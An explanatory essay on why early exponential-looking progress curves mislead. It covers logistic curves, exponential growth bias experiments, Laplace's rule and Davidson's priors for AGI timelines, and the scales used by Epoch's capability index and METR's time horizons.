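# Why exponential-looking progress can mislead: early curves, later slowdowns and the total effort invested

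## What exponential and S-shaped growth look like at the start

Technology forecasts often begin with a chart of progress over time, on which the line climbs faster each year than the year before. Engineers have long drawn such charts for computer chips, and researchers now draw them for the abilities of AI systems. Anyone forecasting from such a chart has to decide how far to trust the line beyond its last point. The usual model for the line is exponential growth, which means growth by the same percentage in each equal period. An S-curve, also called a sigmoid, starts almost the same way and then slows towards a ceiling. The two are very hard to tell apart early on, and people misjudge even exponential growth, which is the simpler of the two.

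### Exponential growth and its doubling time

A quantity y that grows exponentially follows the formula

y = y0·e^(kt)

where y0 is the starting level, t is the time elapsed, k is the growth rate and e is the constant 2.718. What makes the growth exponential is that the amount added at any moment is proportional to the amount already there: y' = ky, with y' for the speed at which y changes. Money at compound interest grows like this, and so does a colony of bacteria while its food lasts.

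The doubling time is the time T after which e^(kT) equals 2. Taking logarithms gives T = (ln 2)/k, or about 0.693/k. T doesn't depend on the starting level or the date, so the quantity takes as long to go from 1 to 2 as from 512 to 1,024. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, Kucharski gives the "rule of 72" for mental arithmetic, which says that something growing by x% a week doubles in roughly 72/x weeks. Growth of 9% a week therefore means a doubling about every eight weeks. He adds that ten doublings come to roughly a thousandfold increase.

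The table below shows a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year. The last two columns give its height on a chart 100 mm tall, first on an ordinary axis from 0 to 1,024, then on a log scale from 1 to 1,024, where equal distances represent equal multiples.

| Year | Level | Added during the year | Height on ordinary axis (mm) | Height on log scale (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0.1 | 0 |
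| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 20 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.8 | 30 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 1.6 | 40 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 3.1 | 50 |
| 6 | 64 | 32 | 6.3 | 60 |
| 7 | 128 | 64 | 12.5 | 70 |
| 8 | 256 | 128 | 25 | 80 |
| 9 | 512 | 256 | 50 | 90 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 100 | 100 |

The chart is 100 mm tall, so each height in millimetres on the ordinary axis is also a percentage of the final level. Halfway through the decade, the quantity has reached 3% of its final level. The tenth year alone adds 512, which is half the final level and slightly more than the previous nine years combined.

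Exponential growth can look slower than steady growth at first. A special report on mathematics in Inference compares a series that starts at 1 and doubles at every step with one that starts at 1 and gains 10 at every step. The steady series leads 51 to 32 at step five, but trails 61 to 64 at step six and 101 to 1,024 at step ten.

### What a log scale shows

On the log scale the same eleven numbers lie on a straight line. The logarithm of the growth formula is ln y = ln y0 + kt, a line with slope k, so a steeper line means faster percentage growth. A log scale is therefore the quickest way to check whether growth is exponential. If the line curves upwards, the percentage growth rate is rising. Halley (2026), in *Hyper-exponential growth in an epidemic model*, gives the example of the human population, whose doubling time shortened over most of history as its numbers rose. If the line flattens,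 the percentage growth rate is falling, but that need not mean a ceiling is near. The series that gains 10 at every step also flattens on a log scale, and it has no ceiling.

Large shortfalls look small on a log scale. At year ten, a point only 5 mm below the line stands for 724 instead of 1,024. Extending the line is also riskier than it looks, as Cook points out in *Trying to fit exponential data*. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms is easy and reliable, but the margin of error around the extended line widens steadily on the log scale, and therefore exponentially on the original scale. If an analyst knows only that the pace is between 0.9 and 1.1 doublings a year, a quantity that starts at 1 could be anywhere from 512 to 2,048 after ten years, and from about 262,000 to 4.2 million after twenty.

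### Why an exponential has no "knee"

An exponential has no date at which it turns sharply upwards, though on an ordinary axis it seems to run flat for a while and then reach such a "knee". Moving s years along the curve multiplies every value by the same factor, because e^(k(t+s)) = e^(ks)·e^(kt). Any ten-year stretch therefore looks exactly like any other once the vertical axis fits its values.

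An exponential curve drawn on a chart has a point where it bends most sharply, but the year where that point falls depends on the chart's scale. The bend is sharpest where the drawn line rises about 0.7 mm for every millimetre across, so stretching either axis moves it to a different year. On a square chart of the table above, which ends at year ten, the sharpest bend falls at about year 6.7. If the chart is extended to twenty years, the bend moves to year 15.7, and year ten sits only a tenth of a millimetre above the baseline. If the chart stops at year five, the bend appears at year 2.7. So for a true exponential, the impression that growth "took off" a few years ago comes mostly from where the chart stops.

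### The logistic curve

The commonest S-curve is the logistic curve, whose equation adds one factor to that of the exponential:

y' = k(1 − y/L)y

L is the ceiling, or asymptote, and the factor in brackets is the share of the ceiling still unfilled. While y is tiny compared with L, that factor is close to 1 and the equation is almost the exponential one. The relative growth rate falls linearly as y rises, to 90% of k at a tenth of the ceiling, half of k at half the ceiling, and a tenth of k at nine-tenths.

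The amount added per period keeps rising for some time after the percentage rate begins to fall, because a lower percentage of a much larger quantity can still be a larger amount. On the logistic curve, growth is proportional to y(1 − y/L), which is greatest at y = L/2, half the ceiling. After this inflection point, each period adds less than the one before. Unlike the knee, the inflection point has the same date however much of the curve the chart covers. On other S-curves it comes at a different height. For the Gompertz curve, which is common in biology, it is at about 37% of the ceiling.

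*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* reports a logistic fit to the regrowth of hard corals on a stripped reef, with a growth rate of 0.9131 a year, a starting cover of 0.72% of the area and a ceiling of 79.74%. Those values imply a doubling time of about nine months at the start and an inflection point after about five years, at 40% cover. After two years, an exponential with the same start and rate would give 4.5% cover, while the logistic gives 4.3%. That gap is about a tenth of the ordinary scatter in the measurements, which is why early data rarely reveal the ceiling. *Reproductive Potential and Population Growth of the Worm Enchytraeus buchholzi* shows the same overlap in a laboratory population of worms, with the fitted exponential and logistic curves close together from day 1 to day 7.

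The two coral curves stop overlapping abruptly. After four years, the exponential curve is at 28% and the logistic curve is at 21%. After eight years, the logistic curve has reached 74%, while exponential growth would require more than ten times the region's seabed.

### How people misjudge exponential growth

People tend to guess too low when a quantity compounds, a tendency psychologists call exponential growth bias. The experiment that later researchers usually cite first is Wagenaar and Sagaria's, published in 1975. They gave people a series of yearly values, each about 2.7 times the last, and asked for the value in 1979, the tenth year of the series. If the series continues exponentially, that value is e^10, or about 22,000. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

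Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, restate the 1975 result as a simple model. People continue the series by multiplying by a constant factor, as an exponential requires, but typically use less than a fifth of the true exponent. Someone who continued the doubling table from year five with exactly a fifth of the true exponent would reach 64 in year ten instead of 1,024. Showing people a longer run of past values did not improve their guesses.

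The 1975 numbers may be unreliable. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the study "seriously flawed" and objects that researchers still cite it. Tasks that show people a series without context have another weakness, because participants who expect the growth to slow will give low estimates even if they perceive the series correctly.

A later experiment avoids that weakness by stating the growth rate. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) asked 459 students from outside science and engineering about a hypothetical epidemic in a country with 974 cases. The experiment took place on 25 and 26 March 2020, while Swiss universities were closed because of Covid-19. Each student received one of four versions of the question at random and was asked not to use a calculator.

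| What the students read | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated the growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases grow by 26% a day | How many cases in 30 days? | about 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Cases double every 3 days | How many cases in 30 days? | about 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| Cases grow by 26% a day | How long until 1 million cases? | 30 days | 30 days | 42% |
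| Cases double every 3 days | How long until 1 million cases? | 30 days | 30 days | 21% |

Thirty days at three days per doubling is ten doublings, the same growth as in the table of yearly doublings. A student who took 26% of the original 974 and added that amount every day would have reached about 8,600 cases. The median answer of 15,000 is much closer to this than to a million, so most of the shortfall came from leaving out the compounding. When the same growth was described by its doubling time, the median answer was seventeen times higher, and when students had to give dates instead of case numbers, the median answer was correct. Knowing about the bias did not protect the students from it.

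People also misremember exponential growth they have just lived through. In the same month, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans to estimate the country's total coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so their estimates rose in a nearly straight line, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. In another study, the team told every participant the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, then asked them to forecast the total 15 days ahead. Participants who were told to work in three-day steps gave final figures 173% higher than those who answered in one go.

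People also underestimate exponential growth when they see it on a chart, and the choice of axis affects how much. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) had 521 people extend trends in scatterplots. Participants extended linear trends accurately but noisy exponential ones too low, and a log scale reduced the error. The 122 participants in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, who judged 20 figures each, also underestimated most on ordinary axes. The easiest remedy for a reader is to redraw the chart on a log scale, read off the doubling time, and count the doublings between today's level and the level that matters.

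### Two opposite misreadings

Given the experiments, we would expect people to extend the flat part of a curve in a roughly straight line and conclude that little will happen. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who earlier worked on Google DeepMind's game-playing systems, accuses observers of AI of a similar mistake in his September 2025 essay "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again". The podcast episode *Are We Misreading the AI Exponential?*, in which he discusses the essay, illustrates the argument with the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. If that length doubles every three to four months, the trend points to systems that work autonomously for a full day by 2026 and match experts across a broad range of work by 2027. Three or four doublings a year multiply the length by 8 to 16, so AI systems limited to one-hour tasks would, a year later,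 handle tasks that take one or two working days. Someone who extended the trend in a straight line would expect them to remain limited to short tasks for much longer.

The opposite mistake is to take a recent surge as proof that it will last. "Nothing grows exponentially forever," Cook writes. Growth uses up something, such as food, customers or money, and slows when that runs short. A chart that extends an exponential curve without showing what the growth depends on omits the factor that determines when it will end.

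Schrittwieser and Cook do not contradict each other. Knowing that growth must end some day does not tell us when, which is what people disagree about. Suppose two forecasters agree that a curve is logistic. One places the present at the midpoint and expects the quantity to double once more at most. The other places it at 1% of the ceiling and expects a hundredfold rise. Their agreement on the shape does not show which of them is right. The psychological experiments do not favour the second forecaster either, because a real chart leaves it uncertain whether the growth rate will hold. In the best of the experiments, the researchers fixed the rate in advance and tested only whether people could work out its consequences.

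A chart of progress plots output, such as the speed of a chip or the length of a task, but usually omits the researchers, money and computing that produced it. Suppose two laboratories each start with ten people and double their output every year, but the first keeps its staff constant while the second has to double its staff every year. Their output charts are identical. The second laboratory needs 10,240 people by year ten and more than ten million by year twenty, so its output growth will slow when its hiring does. Effort matters just as much when interpreting a flat start. Ten years of little progress may mean that a problem is hard, or only that hardly anyone was working on it. To tell which, one has to count the total effort spent up to that point as well as the years.

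## What a long slow start shows once total effort is counted

Suppose a field puts 10% more effort into a problem every year. If this year's effort is 1, last year's was 1/1.1, the year before's was 1/1.1², and the whole series back to the beginning adds up to about 11. This year alone therefore holds 1/11, or 9%, of all the effort anyone has ever spent on the problem. For yearly effort that grows by a factor g, the latest year's share is

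1 − 1/g

once growth has gone on long enough to make the first years negligible. The latest doubling time always holds half of the total.

| Yearly effort | Share in the latest year | Share in the latest ten years | Period holding the latest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant for 70 years | 1.4% | 14% | 35 years |
| Grows 10% a year | 9% | 61% | 7.3 years |
| Doubles every year | 50% | 99.9% | 1 year |
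| Quadruples every year | 75% | 99.9999% | 6 months |

If effort in a field grows by 10% a year for 70 years, the first 35 years account for about 3% of the total. AI research roughly fits this pattern. Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) uses a count of peer-reviewed AI papers that rose from 10,319 to 88,429 in twenty years, or 11.4% a year. If papers track effort, and if they had always grown at that pace, about two-thirds of all the effort up to 2019 came in the last ten years. Computing grew even faster, with spending on the largest training runs rising more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018, so growth by a factor of three or four a year is plausible.

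In his report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year since, this person has heard only how much effort went into the research and that nobody has yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks what chance this person should give to AGI by 2036. The question leaves out everything AI systems have achieved, so the answers are starting points rather than forecasts. But it isolates how much we can learn from a record of failure alone.

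### Laplace's rule, in years and in effort

The oldest tool for this is Laplace's rule of succession. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and begin by regarding every value of that chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n failures and no success, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). After 70 failed years it is 1/72, or 1.4%. For the next m trials together the rule gives

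m/(n + m + 1)

By the end of 2020, researchers had tried for 64 years to build AGI without success. Given that record, the estimated probability of AGI in the next 16 years, by 2036, is 16/81, or about 20%.

A trial in the rule can be a small unit of effort instead of a year, such as one researcher working for one year. Then n is the total effort so far and m is next year's effort. If the total is large and grows by a factor g, the formula again reduces to 1 − 1/g. After the same 70 failed years, the chance of success next year is then 9% if total effort grows by 10% that year, and 75% if it quadruples. Counting effort can also lower the estimate. If yearly effort has been shrinking by 10% a year for 70 years, next year's chance is about 0.006%, far below the 1.4% from counting years.

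The 75% figure isn't credible because it follows from Laplace's starting assumption that the first trial has a 50% chance of success. If each trial is a year, Davidson points out, this assumption implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. The ten-year figure rises to 99% if each trial is a month and falls to 83% if each is two years. If each trial is a researcher-year, the assumption gives one person a 50% chance of solving the problem in a year.

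Every doubling of total effort therefore gets a 50% chance of success, however many doublings have already failed. Quadrupling is two doublings, each with a 50% chance of failure, so it gets a 75% chance of success. The 70 years don't affect the result. Davidson notes that someone counting this way would be just as confident about the next year after a thousand, or a million, years of failure with exponentially growing effort. Assuming a lower chance for the first researcher-year only keeps the yearly chance low for a while, before it climbs to 1 − 1/g and stays there.

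### Spreading belief over the logarithm of the effort needed

The effort-counted rule's idea that equal multiples of total effort deserve equal chances is worth keeping, but the 50% must be dropped. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for the idea without the 50% in a 2014 essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

He had in mind problems that need solving only once, such as economical fusion power or the Goldbach conjecture in mathematics, where we cannot say how much effort they need even to the nearest factor of ten. He gives each problem a difficulty D. Spend less than D and you have nothing; spend D and the problem is solved. His rough test of ignorance is that no tenfold range of D deserves more than about 30% of your belief. Plot such a belief against the logarithm of D and you get a broad, smooth hump, and over the middle of the hump a flat line is a tolerable approximation. Belief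 spread evenly like this is log-uniform. If the problem might need anything from x to y, the chance of having solved it by the time total effort reaches z is

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years is then worth as much as going from a million to two million.

Failure rules out the part of the range already covered, and the belief spreads evenly over what is left. If total effort is now z and the upper limit is y, growth by a factor g brings success with chance ln g / ln(y/z). If the problem could need up to 1,000 times the effort spent so far, the next doubling has a 10% chance of success, because a factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings. Growing the total by 10% has a 1.4% chance, which happens to match Laplace's rule counted in years, and quadrupling it has a 20% chance. With an upper limit of 100 times the effort so far, the chances for 10% growth and quadrupling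 are 2.1% and 30%. With a limit of a million times, they are 0.7% and 10%. The answer depends heavily on a limit that somebody has to guess, but that guess is at least easier to argue over than Laplace's 50%.

This way of counting also weakens the point about recent effort. While effort grows by a steady percentage, the total doubles the same number of times each decade, so under a log-uniform belief an early decade with a handful of researchers covered as much of the range as a late one with thousands. The first 35 years, with only 3% of the effort, therefore account for half of the range covered so far. Even so, a long failure may have ruled out only the lower part of a very wide range, and a field whose effort starts growing faster than before will cover the rest more quickly than its history suggests.

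When the essay was posted on the forum LessWrong as *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, a reader asked for a set of solved problems that showed this pattern of difficulty. Mathematics offers a little evidence. The research group AI Impacts found that a notable unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in a given year. If that rate held roughly steady while the number of mathematicians grew exponentially, each doubling of effort added about the same chance of a solution. But a conjecture is a well-defined goal, and Davidson, who uses the figure, considers it the least informative of his comparisons with AGI.

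### What Davidson changes

His main fix is to replace Laplace's 50% with a "first-trial probability" taken from other fields. In the version he mostly uses, a first-trial probability of 1/N gives a 1/(N + n) chance of success after n failures. For ambitious goals that a serious scientific field was trying to reach, he lists 11 successes with a median time of 75 years, then lowers the chance this implies because the list leaves out failures. The rarity of technologies that transform work and society suggests a chance below 1/130 for the first year. He calls all these comparisons fairly weak, but uses them to settle on a first-trial probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100. His central value of 1/300 gives a 25% chance of AGI in the first hundred years of trying.

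With that starting point, 70 years of failure lower the yearly chance of success from 1/300 to 1/370. For someone who started with Laplace, it falls from 1/2 to 1/72. Decades without a result can be weak evidence that a problem is hard, less because effort has grown than because failure is a large surprise only to someone who expected quick success. Davidson estimates that the failures alone cannot push the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5%, so a sceptic who gives it a tiny chance must have thought AGI very hard before anybody started.

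A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the report, rejected the whole idea, arguing that a "first trial" isn't clearly defined and has no sensible probability. That seems too harsh to us, since the probability can be restated as the chance of success within a century, which people have views about. But the commenter did identify the weakest input. Raising the first-trial probability from 1/1,000 to 1/100 raises the calendar-year result for 2036 from 1.5% to 8.9%.

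The other repair concerns the trial. Davidson makes it a 1% increase in total researcher-years so far. He gets there from a standard economic model of research, in which the level of technology A rises at the speed

A' = δ·L·A^φ

where L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant and φ describes how past progress affects new work. As long as φ is below 1, the equation makes A proportional to R^m, with R the total researcher-years and m = 1/(1 − φ). Each 1% added to R then raises A by a fixed percentage. Add the assumption that each 1% rise in technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and the 1% trial follows. It treats effort in multiples, as Cotton-Barratt does, but failed multiples now lower the chance of the next one.

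Davidson connects the two kinds of trial by assuming that his yearly figures are right for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. His central estimate for AI is 11%, so a calendar year of AI research contains as many 1% steps as two and a half years in a typical field. The 64 failed years therefore count as about 159 and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40, which raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. Faster growth makes past failure count more heavily against AGI, but it also makes future success more likely, and the second effect is larger.

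For compute, the trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount anyone has used to train an AI system. Davidson's central assumption is that five doublings of compute are equivalent to one doubling of researcher-years. He bases this on an OpenAI analysis in which better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, 44-fold in seven years. That reduction is equivalent to 5.5 doublings of compute, and total researcher-years doubled about once in the same period.

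The table below gives his estimated chances of AGI by 2036, given that it had not been developed by the end of 2020. Each column combines a low, central or high first-trial probability with a matching forecast of how fast effort will grow.

| A trial is | Low | Central | High | High, counting failures only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A 1% rise in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
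| A 1% rise in the largest training compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The compute row is high partly because its central and high figures give half their weight to a recent starting date, which is unrelated to growth. Davidson then averages the rules, with some weight on AGI being impossible, and lowers the weight of any rule that would have predicted AGI before 2020. One aggressive compute rule starts with half the weight in a pair and ends with 23%. The overall result is 8%, within a range from 1% to 18%. It falls to 4.6% if he also assumes no AGI by the end of 2025.

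We can compare what each rule gives for next year on the problem with 70 failed years, assuming its total effort grew by 10% a year throughout.

| Rule | Total grows by 10% next year | Total quadruples next year |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace, counted in years | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Laplace, counted in effort | 9% | 75% |
| Log-uniform, up to 1,000 times the effort so far | 1.4% | 20% |
| 1% steps in researcher-years, first-trial probability 1/300 | 0.5% | 7% |

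The last row uses Davidson's central settings. If compute is what quadruples, his exchange rate reduces the 7% to a little over 1%. If total researcher-years had quadrupled in each of the 70 years, the chance for the next year would also be about 1%, because 140 doublings would already have passed without success. The rules' estimates of how much a sudden burst of effort raises the chance of success differ by a factor of more than ten, but every rule that counts effort gives such a year a considerably higher chance than an ordinary one.

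### Where the argument breaks down

Effort in AI grew enormously between 1956 and 2020, and AI systems gained many abilities, but the field did not achieve AGI in Davidson's sense. Davidson cites a count of 22,400 publishing researchers in 2019, and if there were ten in 1956, the field grew by 13% a year. The compute used in the largest training run rose by more than 17 orders of magnitude, from what a dollar would buy in 1956 to what OpenAI used in 2020 to train the language model GPT-3 for about $4.6 million. The price of computing fell by 11 orders of magnitude over the same period.

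Laplace's rule counted in researcher-years would have given AGI an 11.5% chance in each of 63 years, which makes the chance of 63 failures in a row about 1 in 2,200. Under Davidson's central researcher-year rule, the same run had a chance of about 60%. The failures are good evidence against Laplace's rule but not much evidence for Davidson's, since any rule that starts out pessimistic enough would also make such a run likely. A better test, which Davidson lists as work still to do, would take technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter and check how often the method gave sensible odds.

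Effort can grow like this without success because it went into the wrong approach. Past failures then tell us little about the right approach, and one should start counting when work on it began. When Davidson starts counting in 2000, about when his colleague estimates that computing on the scale of a human brain first became affordable, his high figure for researcher-years rises from 15% to 25%. But if next year's money goes into the same wrong approach, even a fourfold increase won't help. The extreme case is a goal that nobody can reach, such as turning lead into gold by alchemy. Even here, repeated failure can be weak evidence that the goal is impossible. Someone who starts out 20% confident that AGI is impossible, and expects a first-year chance of 1/300 if it is possible, should be 23% confident after 64 failed years. With a first-year chance of 1/10 instead, the same failures raise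 that confidence to 67%.

A different problem arises when a project cannot succeed until total effort passes a threshold, as in Cotton-Barratt's case of a project that contains a predictable task of known size. Failure below the threshold is no evidence, and growth in effort brings no chance of success until the threshold is reached. Goals that need several separate achievements behave similarly. When Davidson splits AGI into independent parts that must all be finished, the chance of success is close to zero in the early years and overtakes that of the simple model after 25 to 50 years. If he keeps the chance for the first century fixed, splitting AGI into two parts raises his estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and splitting it into a hundred raises it to 6.9%.

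That increase depends on not knowing how many parts are left. If we do know, we can apply Laplace's rule to each part, counting in years. With one part unsolved after 64 years, the chance of finishing by 2036 is 20%. With two it is 4%, and with three it is 0.8%. Three unrelated things that AI still can't do, and that people have tried to solve since the 1950s, would therefore be a much better argument for a long wait than the length of the wait so far. But it is hard to establish that they are unrelated, because a single advance may solve several at once.

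Steeply falling returns do the most damage because they undermine growth in effort itself. In the research model, when φ = 0.5, doubling total effort quadruples the level of technology. When φ = −3, doubling effort raises it by only 19%. Doubling technology at that value takes sixteen times the effort. Economists have measured large falls in research productivity in several fields. Davidson matched his 1% trials to the record of typical fields, so they allow for ordinary diminishing returns. If returns in AI fall faster than usual, his figures for researchers and compute are too high.

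In his model, the chance of reaching AGI also depends heavily on research effort continuing to grow. If the number of AI researchers rises by 4.3% a year for 150 years and then stays constant, there is a 67% chance that AGI has still not been developed when the growth ends. More than a million years later, that chance is 41%.

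## Choosing a measure of progress

Davidson's calculations depended only on whether AGI had arrived, so they could ignore how good AI systems had become in the meantime. A chart of progress has to measure how good they are, and the choice of measure largely determines the shape of the line. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which the best AI models have risen in nearly a straight line. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task they can complete, and by that measure the same models have improved exponentially. Neither group has made a mistake, because "linear" and "exponential" describe progress on their particular measures. Applying either word to AI itself requires a further argument.

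### What a scale allows us to say

Ranking cups of water from coldest to hottest by touch uses an ordinal scale, which gives only their order. Celsius is an interval scale, on which equal steps stand for equal amounts, so the rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same as the rise from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is just the point where water freezes. Kelvin is a ratio scale because it starts from absolute zero. In kelvins, 10°C is 283 and 20°C is 293, so 20°C is about 3.5% hotter.

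| Scale | Relabelling that loses nothing | Claims it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Anything that keeps the order | Better, worse |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | Steady, speeding up, slowing down |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | Twice as much, 10% more each year |

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage, so measuring it requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero. When water warms from 10°C to 20°C to 30°C, its temperature rises by 100% and then 50% if calculated in Celsius, but by 3.5% and then 3.4% in Kelvin.

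An ordinal scale fixes only the order of its levels, so the shape of a rising line depends on the numbers we assign to them. A quantity that doubles every year from 1 to 1,024 curves upwards on an ordinary axis and is straight on a log scale. If we label each level with the square root of the number of doublings needed to reach it, the labels run 0, 1, 1.41, 1.73 and so on up to 3.16, and growth slows every year. All three versions put the years in the same order. We can even make any rising curve straight by labelling each level with the date when the quantity reached it. With a log scale, the axis at least shows the original values, so a reader can undo the transformation.

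In *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that AI capability has no interval scale, let alone a ratio scale. He separates two steps that a chart usually combines, one from the score to what the test measures and another from there to what we care about. Both steps are short for sprinting, where someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. They are longer for mathematics. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who scores 4, but nobody would say they are 50% better.

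Temperature once had a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol expand differently, so thermometers made with them disagree between the points where they are calibrated to match. Physicists took a long time to work out a common scale, correcting theory and instruments against each other. A reader who replied to the essay thought Lewis had made even the finished scale sound too simple, because cooling something by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature. That is fair, but physicists know what an equal step in Kelvin means and can say when another scale would suit them better, while nobody has a theory of AI capability that would let them do the same.

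### Benchmark percentages

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and the score is usually the percentage a model gets right. Such a score can't exceed 100%, so it can't keep growing exponentially. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, an essay on Substack, makes this point about four charts by Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School. One chart fits an exponential curve to five scores on GDPval, a benchmark that compares AI work with that of human experts. The curve doubled every 237 days and reached 87% on 5 March 2026, so it would pass 100% around 21 April.

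The essay then concludes that AI improvement is itself logistic and slowing. We don't think that follows, because a score near 100% has to flatten however fast the model is improving. Suppose a model halves its error rate every year, starting from 50%. Its scores are 50%, 75%, 87.5% and about 94%, so each year's gain is half the one before, even though the error rate is falling exponentially. Whether the score or the error rate matters more depends on the use. In Lewis's examples, an autopilot may be worthless until it has eliminated the last fraction of a percent of errors, while a system that makes scientific breakthroughs could be transformative at almost any success rate above zero.

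Scores also have a floor. The first GPT model and GPT-2 would both get 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns 25%. Errors in the answer key can also put the real ceiling below 100%. A benchmark is therefore useful for comparing models only over a limited range of ability. Most benchmarks now saturate within a few years or even months, meaning that the best models score close to the ceiling. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody has yet built tests hard enough for the AI systems of 2035, which is a further difficulty for forecasters.

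### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch's way round saturation is to join many benchmarks into one long scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which rests on one formula:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic curve. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope α sets how quickly the score rises with C. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. For the score to go from 20% to 80%, the expression inside σ has to rise by 2.77, so C has to rise by 2.77/α, which is about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

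Starting with only the scores, a computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce them. Models tested on several benchmarks link the easy benchmarks to the hard ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left release dates and computing out of the fit, so they did not build in the nearly straight line over time.

The zero and the unit are arbitrary. The predicted scores stay the same if we add 10 to every C and every D, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention, which doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Equal intervals are meant to be comparable, though. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150.

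That claim depends on the choice of σ. On the logistic curve, going from 88% to 98% on a benchmark takes nearly twice the gain in capability that going from 27% to 50% does. If scores rose in a straight line with capability between 0% and 100%, the first step would take less than half the gain that the second does. Ho and colleagues tried such a line, and Lewis notes that it fitted the data as well as the logistic did, with an R² (the share of the variation explained) of 0.868 against 0.864. We cannot tell from the data which spacing is right.

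Lewis considers this a minor problem, because switching curves changes the gaps between neighbouring models but hardly alters the overall picture. He worries more that benchmarks change along with the models. Designers want tests that separate today's best systems, and he finds that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times those of older ones. The formula can allow for this only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same curve, shifted or stretched. If that assumption is wrong, a change in the tests can look like a change in the models. Lewis suspects this happened with the acceleration that Epoch found in 2024, though he calls his evidence far from conclusive.

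The index also failed a small test of "impressiveness". In the 2025 version, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many users had found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that the steady run of releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had dulled people's reactions, or that they had too little data on older models. Lewis argues that the intervals come from modelling assumptions and are not guaranteed to match anyone's impressions.

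### METR's time horizon

METR starts from a quantity with a natural unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. The original suite had about 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, from a few seconds to many hours long. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the main authors of the paper that introduced the measure, describes how the team timed professionals on many of the tasks and estimated the rest. It then ran each AI model on the suite and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

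P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task and β is the slope. The horizon h is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. If the logarithms are to base 2 and β is 0.69, the odds of success are h to t. A model with a one-hour horizon then completes two-thirds of half-hour tasks, a third of two-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour tasks.

The horizon does not measure how long an AI system works, since the system is usually much faster than a person on the tasks it can do. The estimates are also imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) later found that most reasonable changes to the statistical model would lower the recent 50% horizons, though generally within their wide confidence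 intervals.

A single slope can also produce odd results. According to Lewis, editing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds at all the short tasks it failed lowers its horizon by about a quarter, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% sooner.

### One set of models, two shapes

METR's formula is the same as Epoch's, with log h in place of C and log t in place of D. METR measures difficulty in time, while Epoch infers it from scores, but in both cases the fitted ability is a term inside σ. Epoch publishes that ability on a convenient scale, and METR publishes h, which is a constant raised to the power of the ability. If ability rises by the same amount each year, Epoch's index therefore rises in a straight line and METR's horizon grows exponentially.

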